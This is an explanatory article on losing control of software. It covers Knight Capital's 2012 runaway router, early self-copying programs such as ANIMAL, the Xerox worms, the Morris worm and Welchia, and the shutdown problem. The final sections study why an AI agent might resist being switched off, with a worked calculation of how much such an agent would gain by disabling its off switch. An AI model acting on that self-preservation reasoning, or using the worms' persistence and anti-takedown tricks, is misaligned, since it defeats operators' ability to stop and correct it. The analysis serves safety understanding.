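# Loss of control over self-replicating and persistent software

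## What does it mean to lose control of a running program?

Loss of control over software means that the people who run a program can no longer set goals for it and reliably achieve them, or can no longer prevent and reverse what it does. The worry is about as old as computing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Today the phrase appears mostly in writing about artificial intelligence and in rules for it, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

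Operators can lose control of a program even if it isn't intelligent. It can copy itself faster than anyone removes the copies. It can acquire an aim, or just a tendency to keep running, that nobody intended. Or it can change the judgement, incentives or habits of the people in charge until they stop correcting it.

### Builders, operators and users

The builder of a system is the person or organisation that designed or trained it. The operator runs it and could in principle change or stop it. A user interacts with the system but has no authority over it. The builder and operator are often the same firm, but a hospital may run scheduling software it bought. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an AI model once its builder has published the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make it up.

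These parties can want different things. A builder may profit from a product that is hard to leave, while the operator wants to be free to switch. An operator may want users to stay on a site longer than the users themselves want to. So a failure for one party need not be a failure for the others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, which was a problem for the airline but less clearly one for passengers who received a discount. It also mentions Dutch benefits applicants who were wrongly flagged for fraud by an automated system they had no say over.

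Anyone who claims that control was lost needs to specify who lost it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. That definition suits a study of AI laboratories. It fits less well when the developer is no longer involved and someone else has to shut the program down, so it is usually better to ask whether the operator has lost control.

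### The control loop

A thermostat shows the basic mechanism of control. Someone wants an office to stay between 18 and 22 °C. A sensor reads the temperature, a rule compares the reading with the target and selects a response, and a heater or cooler carries it out. The sensor then takes a new reading, which reflects the effect of that response. This repeated cycle of observing, deciding and intervening is a control loop. It has to repeat because the weather keeps changing, and a heater setting chosen at eight in the morning will probably be wrong by noon.

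There are two loops in that office. The thermostat regulates the room but sets no goals of its own. A person regulates the thermostat. She notices that the room feels wrong, works out whether the target or the device is at fault, and turns the dial or pulls the plug. Control of software also depends on the operator's loop around the program, which can break while the program's own loop runs flawlessly.

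Chin and colleagues build on this picture to define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, such as any temperature between 18 and 22 °C. Under this definition, nobody is in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or of winning the lottery honestly, because no method is reliable. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever anyone does.

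They also define control formally. Let f(g, s) be "yes" if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably bring it about, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control in general if they only ever choose pairs for which the answer is "yes". They are in control *of a particular goal* g if f(g, s) is "yes" for at least one system s available to them. The second definition is the useful one for software, because an operator can have an excellent way to start a program but no way to stop it.

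### What control requires

Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control, including that the operator must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth having. For example, a retailer whose shops lose money has to be able to change its product range or close the shops. The inability to reset goals is easy to overlook because the system may seem to be working while it goes on achieving a goal its operator no longer wants.

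The control loop must also work, and any of its steps can fail. Readings can arrive late or be too coarse to use. Whoever makes the decisions may freeze or follow a rule that no longer fits. An intervention can come at the wrong time or act on the wrong target. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator must have a model of the system it regulates. An operator who misunderstands the program will therefore choose the wrong intervention, even when the controls work well.

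Control also requires capacity. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* (1956) holds that a system can keep to its goal only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If ten disturbances each need their own response and the operator has only four responses, at least six disturbances will go unanswered. Variety includes strength and speed, so a heater lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard or if its thermostat takes readings too rarely. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do, because a heater configured never to run at full power will perform like a weak heater on the coldest night. Similarly, an off switch adds no usable capacity if nobody feels authorised to press it.

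Last, the goals of a system's parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time with the right parcels. It does not need them to care about its market share, and a driver's goal of learning the guitar is irrelevant. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one endangers the other.

This last requirement is in tension with capacity. A driver free to choose his route can get around a closed road, but he can also go somewhere he wasn't sent. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describe a similar trade-off in AI. A system that takes every order literally is unsafe (and cannot obey the order "disobey me"), while a system with latitude to interpret orders is harder to predict. They add that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not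 necessary, since enough outside safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control.

Watson and Brezovec (2025) doubt that this kind of control exists, arguing that outsiders can perturb a complex social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec propose, watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. That reply seems right, and the objection is even weaker for software, because somebody can usually unplug the machine. The harder problem is that operators sometimes leave the machine running when they could unplug it.

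### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software lost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, gave an unusually detailed account of the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the account is the SEC's version.

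The program at fault was an order router called SMARS. It received a "parent" order from elsewhere in Knight's systems and sent "child" orders to the market until the parent was filled. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

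Seven years later Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

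At about 8:01 on the morning of the incident, an internal system began sending e-mails to Knight staff. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, each referring to SMARS and to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms, and lagged when volumes were high, which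 made its figures wrong. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these trades came from.

Knight's engineers then tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That left those servers running Power Peg too, and incoming orders now triggered it there.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally ended up some $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

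Knight lost control of Power Peg because feedback failed both inside the program and around it. The program no longer received the reading that should have ended each order. The e-mails went unread and the monitor was late, so the people in charge could see only part of what was happening. They also wrongly blamed the new code, and their one recorded intervention spread the fault from one server to eight. Power Peg had no aim that conflicted with Knight's, and it did not resist anyone or hide anything. Everybody in the building wanted the orders to stop.

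Knight also lacked the capacity to control the router. No team can review 1,500 trades a second, so the only response that could deal with all of them was a crude one, disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that. The router also had no automatic stop. Knight had already had a smaller incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders too.

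### Which failures count

By Chin and colleagues' definition Knight plainly lost control for three quarters of an hour. Under narrower definitions it did not. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, reserve the term for situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Bengio and colleagues require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording because it keeps the field to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different kind of emergency response. (Bengio and colleagues themselves write that the scenarios vary in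 severity.)

The narrow definitions are practical because emergency planners cannot treat every runaway script as a national crisis. But these definitions leave out computer worms, trading programs and other software that is not general-purpose AI. They also leave out cases where people fail to get what they need although no machine has escaped. Chin and colleagues give the example of a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which loses control of its own work without any AI gaining control of anything. Their own definition, by contrast, is so broad that a lorry driver's heart attack counts as loss of control, and it lets whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means. It explains well how control fails but is of little help in deciding when to raise the alarm.

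The EU's Code of Practice takes a middle position, describing risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of definition matters. A coding system recently wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the Code's wording, but not under that of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because people regained control easily. For software in general, the most practical test, adapted from the Code, is whether the operator can still direct, modify and shut down the program.

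Researchers also divide the cases by what the system and the people are doing. In *active* loss of control, the system behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. One proposed cause is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which help with almost any aim. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The political theorist Langdon Winner's "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the technical means they have, is a form of passive loss. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues confine their review to unintended power-seeking within it. Knight does not fit either label well. The router did not get around or oppose oversight,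 and the staff were still trying to oversee it but had never built the means to do so at the machine's speed.

Stix and colleagues sort by outcome instead. They place scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
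- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. A logarithmic formula, 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), converts dollars to a score from 0 to 100, with $550 trillion scoring 100. The threshold scores 62. The $460 million that Knight lost before mid-morning scores about 59, so it would be a deviation.

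The scheme provides useful terms but is weak as a way of measuring harm. Stix and colleagues began with 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate in dollars. They used the same dollar estimate for both scales, so the chart cannot show a mild harm that is impossible to stop or a severe one that ends quickly. The least expensive scenario costs $30 billion, so none of the 12 is a deviation. The works they surveyed estimate the cost of disasters but barely examine Knight-sized failures, which are the kind that actually happen.

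### Broken, borrowed or working as built

It also matters why a program does what its operator does not want. Power Peg malfunctioned. Its code no longer did what its builder had written it to do, and a correct repair would have ended the trouble. A program may also work properly for somebody else. If an intruder's software is running as intended on a company's server, the company has to remove it because there is no fault to repair. Bengio and colleagues consider an AI version of this case, in which a person deliberately designs or instructs a system to undermine human control.

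The remaining case is software whose normal operation works against the operator, with no bug in the ordinary sense and no intruder. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had taught the agent to pursue the wrong thing competently, so a better-functioning agent would only have reached the wrong place sooner. In such cases the operator has to change what the system pursues, and may not learn this until conditions change.

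In practice the three overlap, and an operator may not know during an incident which one she is facing. Stix and colleagues stress that solving misalignment would not remove the danger from "pure malfunctions", and Knight shows how much damage one can do.

Persistent software continues or restarts without anyone making a new decision to run it. Power Peg, for example, stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after its last use because it would remain there unless someone decided to remove it, and on 1 August it started again although nobody had chosen to start it. Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Copying is one way to persist, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the abilities that could let an AI system continue despite attempts to shut it down. But a program can persist for years without copying itself, and one that copies itself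 across a network may still disappear from each machine at the next restart.

The difference matters most to whoever has to stop the program. Knight had eight servers, knew where they were, and could have stopped the program by disconnecting them. An operator whose program copies itself has to find every copy, including those on other people's machines, because a single one left running could restart the spread.

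## How does simple self-copying code get beyond its author's reach?

To spread further than its author planned, a program needs only a way to copy itself to new places and something that keeps running the copies. Three early cases are unusually well documented, two of them by the programmers themselves. None of the programmers meant to do damage.

### ANIMAL and PERVADE, 1975

In *The Animal Episode*, John Walker describes a guessing game he wrote in 1974 for Univac mainframes. The player thought of an animal, and the program tried to identify it by asking questions. Other Univac sites wanted the game, and sending it to them meant mailing magnetic tapes. Walker grew tired of this, and in January 1975 he wrote PERVADE, code that any program could call to distribute itself.

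While the player answered ANIMAL's questions, PERVADE ran in the background and checked every directory that player could access. If a directory had no copy of the game, or an older one, PERVADE installed the current version, but it avoided overwriting unrelated programs of the same name. Some of these directories were shared, and when another user played the game from one, PERVADE gained access to that user's directories too. Eventually someone with system-wide privileges would play, and PERVADE would put a copy in the system library, where everyone could run it. Within days, ANIMAL was in every directory on a machine with hundreds of users.

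PERVADE broke no security rule and exploited no bug. It used only the permissions of whoever was playing.

ANIMAL moved between machines on the tapes that sites routinely exchanged. About a week after its release in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. Engineers there relied on an obscure Univac feature that ran the newest program in a directory when someone typed the directory's name. That was often ANIMAL, so someone trying to start a thermal design program might get the game instead. Several people told Walker that Univac's own software distribution tapes carried the game, though he never confirmed it.

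Walker's colleagues discussed releasing a "hunter", a version that would replace every copy of ANIMAL and then delete itself on a set date. He pointed out that one surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread, and that sites kept archive tapes for decades. *Scientific American* later printed a story in which such a hunter had worked, but according to Walker nobody needed one. In 1976, Univac released an operating system that stored its file tables in a new format, a change it had designed before PERVADE existed. PERVADE's safety checks misread the new tables and rejected every directory as unsuitable for a copy, so the game still ran but no longer spread.

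This is one man's recollection, first published ten years after the events, although he also supplied the source code and an account from the time. It shows a program that did exactly what its author wanted, but he could not withdraw it, and it stopped spreading by accident.

### The Xerox PARC worms

At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network, and many were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes attempts to use these idle machines. The worm was a single computation spread over several machines, with a part, or "segment", on each. To grow, a segment checked whether another machine was idle. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of the worm as the program to load. The segments exchanged status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed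 and started a replacement on another idle machine.

As precautions, the researchers prevented worms from taking over machines that were running something else and left out any code for writing to a local disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted the program a machine normally ran when idle, the worm would take over the machine, load itself and crash. The worm was then still short of a segment, so it searched for another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit and its start-up code no longer worked, but they never confirmed this. They could not tell which machines still held live segments, and some of those they needed to check were behind locked doors.

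But they had built an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet over the network to halt every running worm, and all of them stopped. People then had to restart about 100 crashed machines around the building by hand.

The stop packet worked because every running segment was on a network the researchers could reach and still had intact code for responding to the packet. If the corruption had damaged that code instead, the packet might have had no effect.

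A worm could also grow too large without being corrupted. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement, so when the connection returns, there are two worms of two segments each. Both original segments followed their instructions correctly but acted on false information. Shoch and Hupp responded by making the segments exchange and check more information. A segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others would now shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could restrict or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

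### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the Internet. The network then connected about 60,000 computers, and Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor their security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. The worm entered through flaws in a mail program and in "finger", a service that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and used links between machines that let each other's users in without a password. It ran on only two families of computer and had no instructions to destroy data.

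According to the court, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. Several copies on one machine would slow the machine and reveal the worm, so he had each arriving copy check whether another was already there. A defender could defeat this check by programming a machine to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis of the reconstructed code, describes a slightly different mechanism, in which each copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and a copy that skipped it never took part in thinning out the others. Those copies outlasted the rest, a simple case of selection among copies.

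Even if only one copy in seven becomes permanent, many can build up on a machine when copies arrive often. Morris expected few arrivals, and he expected each machine's normal shutdown every week or two to clear away the surplus. The chronology in *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) includes a machine at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. Had they all succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies on that machine.

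The check was also badly made. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who analysed the program at MIT, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that when two copies detected each other, the loser only marked itself to quit later and meanwhile went on collecting targets and guessing passwords. When several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of one another, all but one could fail the check and become exempt from it. The check could also time out on a slow machine, so overloading made further overloading more likely. Spafford found another fault, this one in the main loop. When a copy ran out of distant machines to infect, it would try to infect a nearby one on every pass, which could make the number of copies on a local network grow exponentially.

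Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, whereas Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faulty check. Neither account measures how much each contributed. At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting for a turn on one machine reached 100, when below ten was normal for such a machine. Princeton's main computer crashed. The overloading also exposed the worm, so a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for longer.

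Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, and he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. the friend posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping it. The warning sat for about 20 hours on a relay computer that was off the network for most of the crisis, and took another six hours to reach the MIT machine where Eichin and Rochlis traced its path. Many sites had switched off their mail to keep the worm out, which was a serious mistake because the worm had other ways in and the fixes were arriving by mail. At Purdue, Spafford could not read a message containing a repair because the worm had overloaded his machine.

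Sites that did act against the worm were often reinfected. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center kept removing it, but their machines reinfected one another. Purdue repaired the mail program on some of its machines, but the worm infected them again. By about 9 p.m. on Thursday, a day after the first infections, Purdue staff had a simple remedy. The worm needed to create a file called "sh" in a certain directory, so an administrator could block it by first creating a directory called "sh" there.

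The worm reached thousands of machines. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Meredith (1989) reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* that a Cornell commission had concluded that Morris acted alone and had described the release as "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences".

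### When copying outpaces takedown

A simple model borrowed from epidemiology explains why removing copies can fail even when defenders work hard at it. Let N be the number of machines a worm can infect and I the number infected at a given moment. Each infected machine would infect b others per hour if all the machines it tried were clean. But some of them already have the worm, and only a share 1 − I/N is clean, so the number of new infections per hour is bI(1 − I/N). Defenders meanwhile clean machines at a takedown rate g, which removes gI per hour. The change in I per hour is therefore:

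bI(1 − I/N) − gI

Take 10,000 machines, a spread rate of 1 per hour and a takedown rate of 0.2 per hour.

| Infected machines | New infections per hour | Cleaned per hour | Net change per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 20 | +79 |
| 4,000 | 2,400 | 800 | +1,600 |
| 8,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 900 | 1,800 | −900 |

Early on, almost every target is clean, so I/N is close to zero and the infection grows at a rate of b − g, or 0.8 per hour. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.8 hours, or about 52 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm passes 4,000 in a little over 11 hours. Growth then slows because more and more attempts hit machines that are already infected. It stops at I = N(1 − g/b), which here is 8,000 machines. At that point, the worm infects 1,600 machines an hour and defenders clean the same number.

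A one-time cleanup does not help much either. If defenders clean all but ten machines and then return to their usual rate, the worm is back on more than 4,000 machines in a little over eight hours. This is why Walker worried about the archive tapes.

If the takedown rate g exceeds the copying rate b, the infection shrinks to nothing from any starting point, because infected machines are cleaned faster than they can infect others. With g at 1.5 per hour, a small infection halves about every 83 minutes. A worm persists only if it copies faster than it is removed, which even a slow worm can do if nobody is looking for it. ANIMAL relied on people playing a game to spread, but hardly anyone was deleting it. Univac's new file tables then cut its spread rate to zero.

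In this model, a machine that has only been cleaned can be infected again, as happened at the Statistics Center, while a patch closes the flaw and permanently protects the machine from the worm. Suppose only V of the 10,000 machines remain vulnerable, and the worm's attempts on the rest fail. The infection then settles at V − Ng/b machines, or V − 2,000 with the same rates as before. If defenders patch half the machines, it settles at 3,000. Once they have patched 8,000, it dies out, even though the takedown rate is still only 0.2.

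The model treats every machine as equally easy to reach and keeps both rates fixed, but in 1988 clogged networks slowed the worm while administrators were unplugging cables. It also counts infected machines, not the copies on each. It is more useful for the condition it identifies than for predicting the size of a particular outbreak.

That condition also helps explain why Internet-wide worms became rarer after the 2000s. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, credits faster patching, organised takedowns and a less uniform Internet, among other causes. Faster patching and greater variety leave fewer targets, and organised takedowns raise g. He also thinks attackers came to prefer stealth and to save valuable flaws for spying or crime, a change unrelated to better defence. His essay is an opinion piece that does not measure these effects. Variety would also offer less protection against a worm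 driven by an AI model that could adapt its attack to each machine.

### Why no virus detector is perfect

Taking down self-copying code depends on finding the copies, but Fred Cohen, who first formally defined "computer virus" in the 1980s, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Unlike a worm, which runs on its own, a virus in Cohen's sense is a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

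The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there were a perfect detector, D, which examined any program and always answered correctly whether it was a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D answers "virus", P exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

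Suppose a detector D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on itself and infects another program only if D classifies P as harmless. D would be wrong about P either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to worms if P copies itself to another machine instead of infecting a program.

This rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a detector could still recognise every virus seen so far, or catch all viruses while raising some false alarms. (Flagging every program would catch all viruses, but it would be useless.) Defenders can also protect a system without having to classify programs. A patch keeps a worm out, and Purdue's directory trick stopped the Morris worm without identifying any copies. An administrator can compare a program with a clean original to find out whether it has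 changed, without knowing what the change does.

In the growth model, defenders can miss some copies on each takedown pass and still win, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies multiply. The main danger is a detector that always misses the same copies, because the takedown rate for those copies is zero and they can keep spreading after the rest are gone.

### Welchia, a worm sent to make repairs

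A defender might also want to use copying because it is so effective. The idea is nearly as old as self-copying programs. In the early 1970s, an experimental program called Creeper moved around the Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner, and one version copied itself. Shoch and Hupp mention a companion program, Reaper, that travelled the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

Someone tried this on a large scale in August 2003. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a Microsoft Windows flaw that already had a patch. Another worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. In terms of the model, Welchia both raised the takedown rate for Blaster and reduced the number of targets.

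Welchia did repair machines, but it also caused serious disruption. To find targets, each copy sent out large numbers of "pings", short messages that check whether a machine is switched on, and the traffic overloaded networks. The systems affected included Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Welchia also installed the patch on machines whose administrators had delayed it for testing, and restarted them without warning. Its author had programmed it to remove itself once a computer's clock reached 2004, but networks were already failing the previous August.

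### What an author gives up on release

An author who releases self-copying code usually loses track of it. The Morris worm contained code to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, but the code was faulty and nothing ever arrived. Spafford could not tell whether Morris had meant to track the worm or to cast suspicion on people at Berkeley. Even working code would have reported only copies that were running and connected, so this method would not have found a copy of ANIMAL stored on tape.

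The author also needs a way to reach the copies. The Xerox researchers had built one beforehand. Morris had only ordinary e-mail, which his worm was obstructing, and his message could reach only people, who then each had to act on it. A built-in stop command would have served him better, but anyone who discovered it could also have used it. He had added the one-in-seven rule so that others could not switch the worm off with a false answer. An author who wants a worm to survive attempts to stop it therefore has a reason to leave out the control he may later need.

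Finally, an author can lack authority over the machines running the code. At Xerox, the worms ran on colleagues' computers with the colleagues' cooperation, and even there a locked door was an obstacle. Morris had no right to use most of the computers his worm reached, so he could not have cleaned them without breaking in again. Welchia's author later did break into computers to clean them. Each administrator could stop only the copies of Morris's worm on her own machines, and nobody operated the worm as a whole. Strangers at different universities stopped it by working out what it did and passing on repairs by e-mail and telephone.

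## Why would a system keep itself running when nobody asked it to?

ANIMAL and the early worms kept going because their programmers had written code to copy them. A system can also keep itself running without being programmed to, either because of its goals or through selection. A system that pursues almost any aim over time will achieve less of it once someone switches it off, so it may do better by avoiding shutdown. Selection can favor persistence even in programs that have no goals. If some copies of a program are harder to remove than others and pass that trait on to their own copies, they can come to make up most of the population.

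### Wiener's bottle factory and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can do more than its makers have put into it, and that they cannot always step in and change what it does. Many people in the 1950s believed the opposite. Wiener, a mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His best example was an IBM checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how it weighed a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

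Wiener feared that machines would carry out their purposes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's industrial equivalent was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

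The owner has the power to stop the factory but finds out too late that he needs to. Wiener expected this wherever machines worked too fast for their supervisors to follow. He compared it to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but she can't stand because she gets no signals about her body's position. Knight Capital's engineers were in a similar position in 2012. Wiener advised anyone starting a machine they could not interrupt to be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire".

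Like Power Peg, the bottle factory keeps running because nobody has told it to stop, not because anything in it resists its owner. Wiener came closer to the idea of a machine that resists when he compared automation with slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. He did not explain why a machine would oppose being stopped.

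Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

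Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but a subsidiary intention can be one the programmer would never have chosen. Someone might tell a machine to make bottles and give it general rules for working out what helps to make them. If staying switched on helps, the machine can derive the intention to stay on from the programmer's instruction, without having a will of its own.

Samuel still held his view two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He also observed that people had used computers mainly to store and process information. His verdict was fair for computers used that way, but they had little opportunity to work out what would help them reach a goal.

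### Staying on as an instrumental goal

The modern argument starts from this gap in Samuel's reply. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it further. They reasoned that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which are things useful for nearly any goal. A program can't keep a warehouse stocked, answer letters or prove theorems after someone shuts it down, so staying on serves its goal even if it has no fear of death.

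Computing power and money are useful for many goals too. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds a gap in this reasoning. Even if staying on would help an agent achieve some goal, the agent may not try to stay on, because it may have other goals that count against doing so. A warehouse program might be trained both to keep the shelves full and to follow its operator's instructions, and whether it resisted a shutdown would depend on how it weighed the two. The argument therefore needs a premise about all of the agent's goals and how much weight it gives each one.

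Thorstad mainly argues against the stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent would usually have reasons to prevent it. His criticism is weaker in everyday cases, such as a program that overfills a warehouse. That wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe, and the program's goal may give it no reason to stop.

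### How much is it worth to stay on?

A small calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward for each step it runs. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one step away counts for 0.99 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.99². After each step, the operator stops the agent with probability 0.05, and a stopped agent earns nothing more.

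Let V be the total discounted reward the agent can expect. It earns 1 now, and with probability 0.95 it will be in the same situation at the next step:

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × V

This gives V = 1 / (1 − 0.9405), or about 16.8. If nobody could ever stop the agent, V would be 1 / (1 − 0.99), which is 100. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore gain by giving up any amount of reward up to about 83 units to disable the off switch, which is more than it would get from 80 steps of work.

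The result depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value if the operator can stop it | Value if nobody can | Most it would pay to prevent stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 100 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 980.4 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps, and the gain is just under 0.1. It wouldn't give up one step's reward to disable the switch. With a factor of 0.999, it would give up almost everything to do so. The operator's behaviour is the same in every row.

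The reward in this example does not refer to the off switch. The agent has an incentive to stay on because it earns no reward once it is off. A builder could easily create this incentive by rewarding useful work without considering shutdown.

The calculation also assumes that every step is worth 1 even after the operator has decided to stop the agent, which Thorstad questions. Operators usually have a reason for stopping a machine, so an agent that understood this would take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Suppose that once the operator wants to stop the agent, each further step is worth −1 instead of 1. Blocking the switch would then lower the agent's expected total from 16.8 to about −66, so it would do best to leave the switch alone.

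For this to work, the harm must lower the agent's own reward. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory has a good reason to stop it, but if the factory's controller is rewarded only for the number of bottles, his reason doesn't affect its reward.

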